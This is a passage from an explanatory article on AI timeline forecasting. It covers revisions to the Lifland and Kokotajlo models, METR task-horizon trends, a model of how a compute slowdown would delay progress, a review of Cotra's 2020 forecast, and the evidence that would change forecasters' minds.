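Lifland has nevertheless become more confident that growth will be faster than exponential. According to AXRP, the first model put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on faster growth and 10% on slower growth, while the second puts 90% on faster growth. In the first model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, methods improved twice as fast. Lifland found that this was a mistake, because researchers use up the easy discoveries first, so the same productivity brings less progress later. Correcting it was one of the main reasons the second model gave later dates.

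The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, after METR published its new task suite and results for newer models.

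Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and it depends on a judgement that nobody can check against a measurement. Mythos Preview later reached a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success, which is nine doublings short of a working year. Nine doublings take three years at a steady four months each, or about two years if each takes 90% as long as the last. A one-year horizon would then arrive in spring 2029 or spring 2028, and Kokotajlo's median falls between those dates.

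### If compute growth slows

The AI Futures models use effective compute instead of calendar time partly because Lifland expects effective compute to grow more slowly in future. Investment, chip production and the number of researchers can't keep growing at recent rates into the 2030s unless AI automates much of the work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would delay AI's ability to complete long tasks.

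Their model has two parts. The task horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of methods. Methods improve because developers use compute for experiments, with each discovery harder to find than the last. Once the process settles down, this gives:

Horizon growth = *e* × (1 + *r*) × compute growth

Each growth rate is the yearly change in a logarithm. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The constant *r* is the percentage by which methods eventually improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

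Whitfill and colleagues estimate *e* at 0.454, which implies a compute multiplier of about 160 with fixed methods. The multiplier falls to about 13 when better methods are included, using their figure of 0.95 for *r*, which is based on earlier work about OpenAI. OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, which corresponds to a multiplier of about ten. The tenfold rule describes that history quite well, but only because methods improved along with compute. The rule as defined here assumes fixed methods, and in that case tasks ten times as long would take far more than ten times the compute.

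The estimate of 0.454 comes from two families of models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods. For most of these models, the researchers inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks. After an adjustment for how far each model was from compute-optimal, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation in horizon within each family. But two families are a small sample, and neither had the heavy RL training of recent models. If RL lets a model turn compute into longer horizons more efficiently, the figure of 160 is too high for current training.

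The researchers then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute follows its earlier trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

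The benefit of extra compute also seemed to shrink slightly in the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to a slight curve in a small dataset.

Its dates already look too late because they extend the slower growth of 2019 to 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, made a similar extrapolation. It started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, assumed a doubling every 218 days and projected a one-month horizon in autumn 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a month by mid-2027. A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone, and would instead affect projects lasting many months or years.

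Whether compute growth will slow in 2028 is also uncertain. In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, a talk to software engineers, Becker (2025) suggested that money may run short before electricity does. He described forecasts in which power and other physical limits stay manageable until 2030, but said even the largest companies and governments can't keep increasing their spending indefinitely.

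The larger uncertainty is the link between compute and better methods. The model assumes that experiments limit progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, don't help. It so rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. That variant assumes that staff grows by 60% a year, and a developer with thousands of automated researchers could deviate much further from the model. METR's researchers expected AI to start automating a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for AI that can complete month-long tasks.

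### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating how fast methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten reviewed it in 2026, drawing on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared Epoch's figures with Cotra's assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's update of her model. Cotra expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch estimates that they became three times as efficient each year. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, though she left out the growing length of training runs.

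She expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s. Davidson's version had given 2043, and the date moved to 2030 when Crox put in Epoch's figures.

The low figure came mostly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years. Cotra assumed that progress on general AI would be slower, since researchers can aim directly at a narrow test. Later research found that methods improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra said at the time that she had spent less effort on this part of the model than on any other.

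The effective horizon matters a lot to anyone who has to choose one of Cotra's estimates, because her median for training compute was ten million times higher for the long range than for the short one. That gap would take about 13 years to cross at the growth she expected but takes about 7 at the actual rate, so faster progress in methods has roughly halved the importance of the horizon. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the horizon made little difference. That is true of the average of her estimates, which stayed close to the one for tasks of hours to days because the highest and lowest cancelled out.

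The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but this doesn't show that her formula is right, because nobody has built the system being forecast. The review also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities such as progress in methods. Under the model, the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast was less than 10%.

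### What would change their minds

In the 2023 debate, Erdil said he would move substantially towards the shorter forecasts if a system trained on some kinds of video game became decent at a completely new kind after about an hour of play. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates after a similar demonstration. Kokotajlo didn't think such transfer was necessary, so its absence would not have changed his mind.

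They also tried a more detailed test. Kokotajlo described a series of stages leading to superintelligence in 2026, and each forecaster gave the probability of AGI by 2027 if events reached each stage. By the fourth stage, millions of people treat an AI agent as a colleague, and the agent keeps learning new skills from its users' tasks. The forecasters' probabilities rose as follows:

| Forecaster | At the start | After the fourth stage |
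|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 90% |
| Cotra | 20% | 75% |
| Erdil | 6% | 30% |

Kokotajlo later judged that the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, some months late and without true continual learning. Erdil answered that the descriptions were too vague to settle the matter and that he had probably imagined something more impressive.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also proposed a clearer test. Kokotajlo designs machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He expected that within four years AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need, while Erdil thought this probably would not happen within fifteen. If it happens within four years, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it doesn't, Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's.

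Narayanan expects the need for real-world practice to limit the pace of progress. In a conversation with Cotra, he said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations, which takes time that extra compute can't shorten. An agent that worked reliably in a new organisation without such practice would be evidence against his view.

If models are getting better at long work in particular, as Lifland's theory implies, METR's curves of success rate against task length should become less steep. He told AXRP that this doesn't seem to be happening yet. If the curves stay just as steep while horizons grow from days to months, his case that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last will be weaker.

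The clearest test of Whitfill and colleagues' model will come when compute growth slows. If horizons keep growing at the old rate for several years after that, their proportional rule is wrong. Forecasters would then need to find out whether models were generalising to longer tasks with little extra training or AI researchers were improving the methods.
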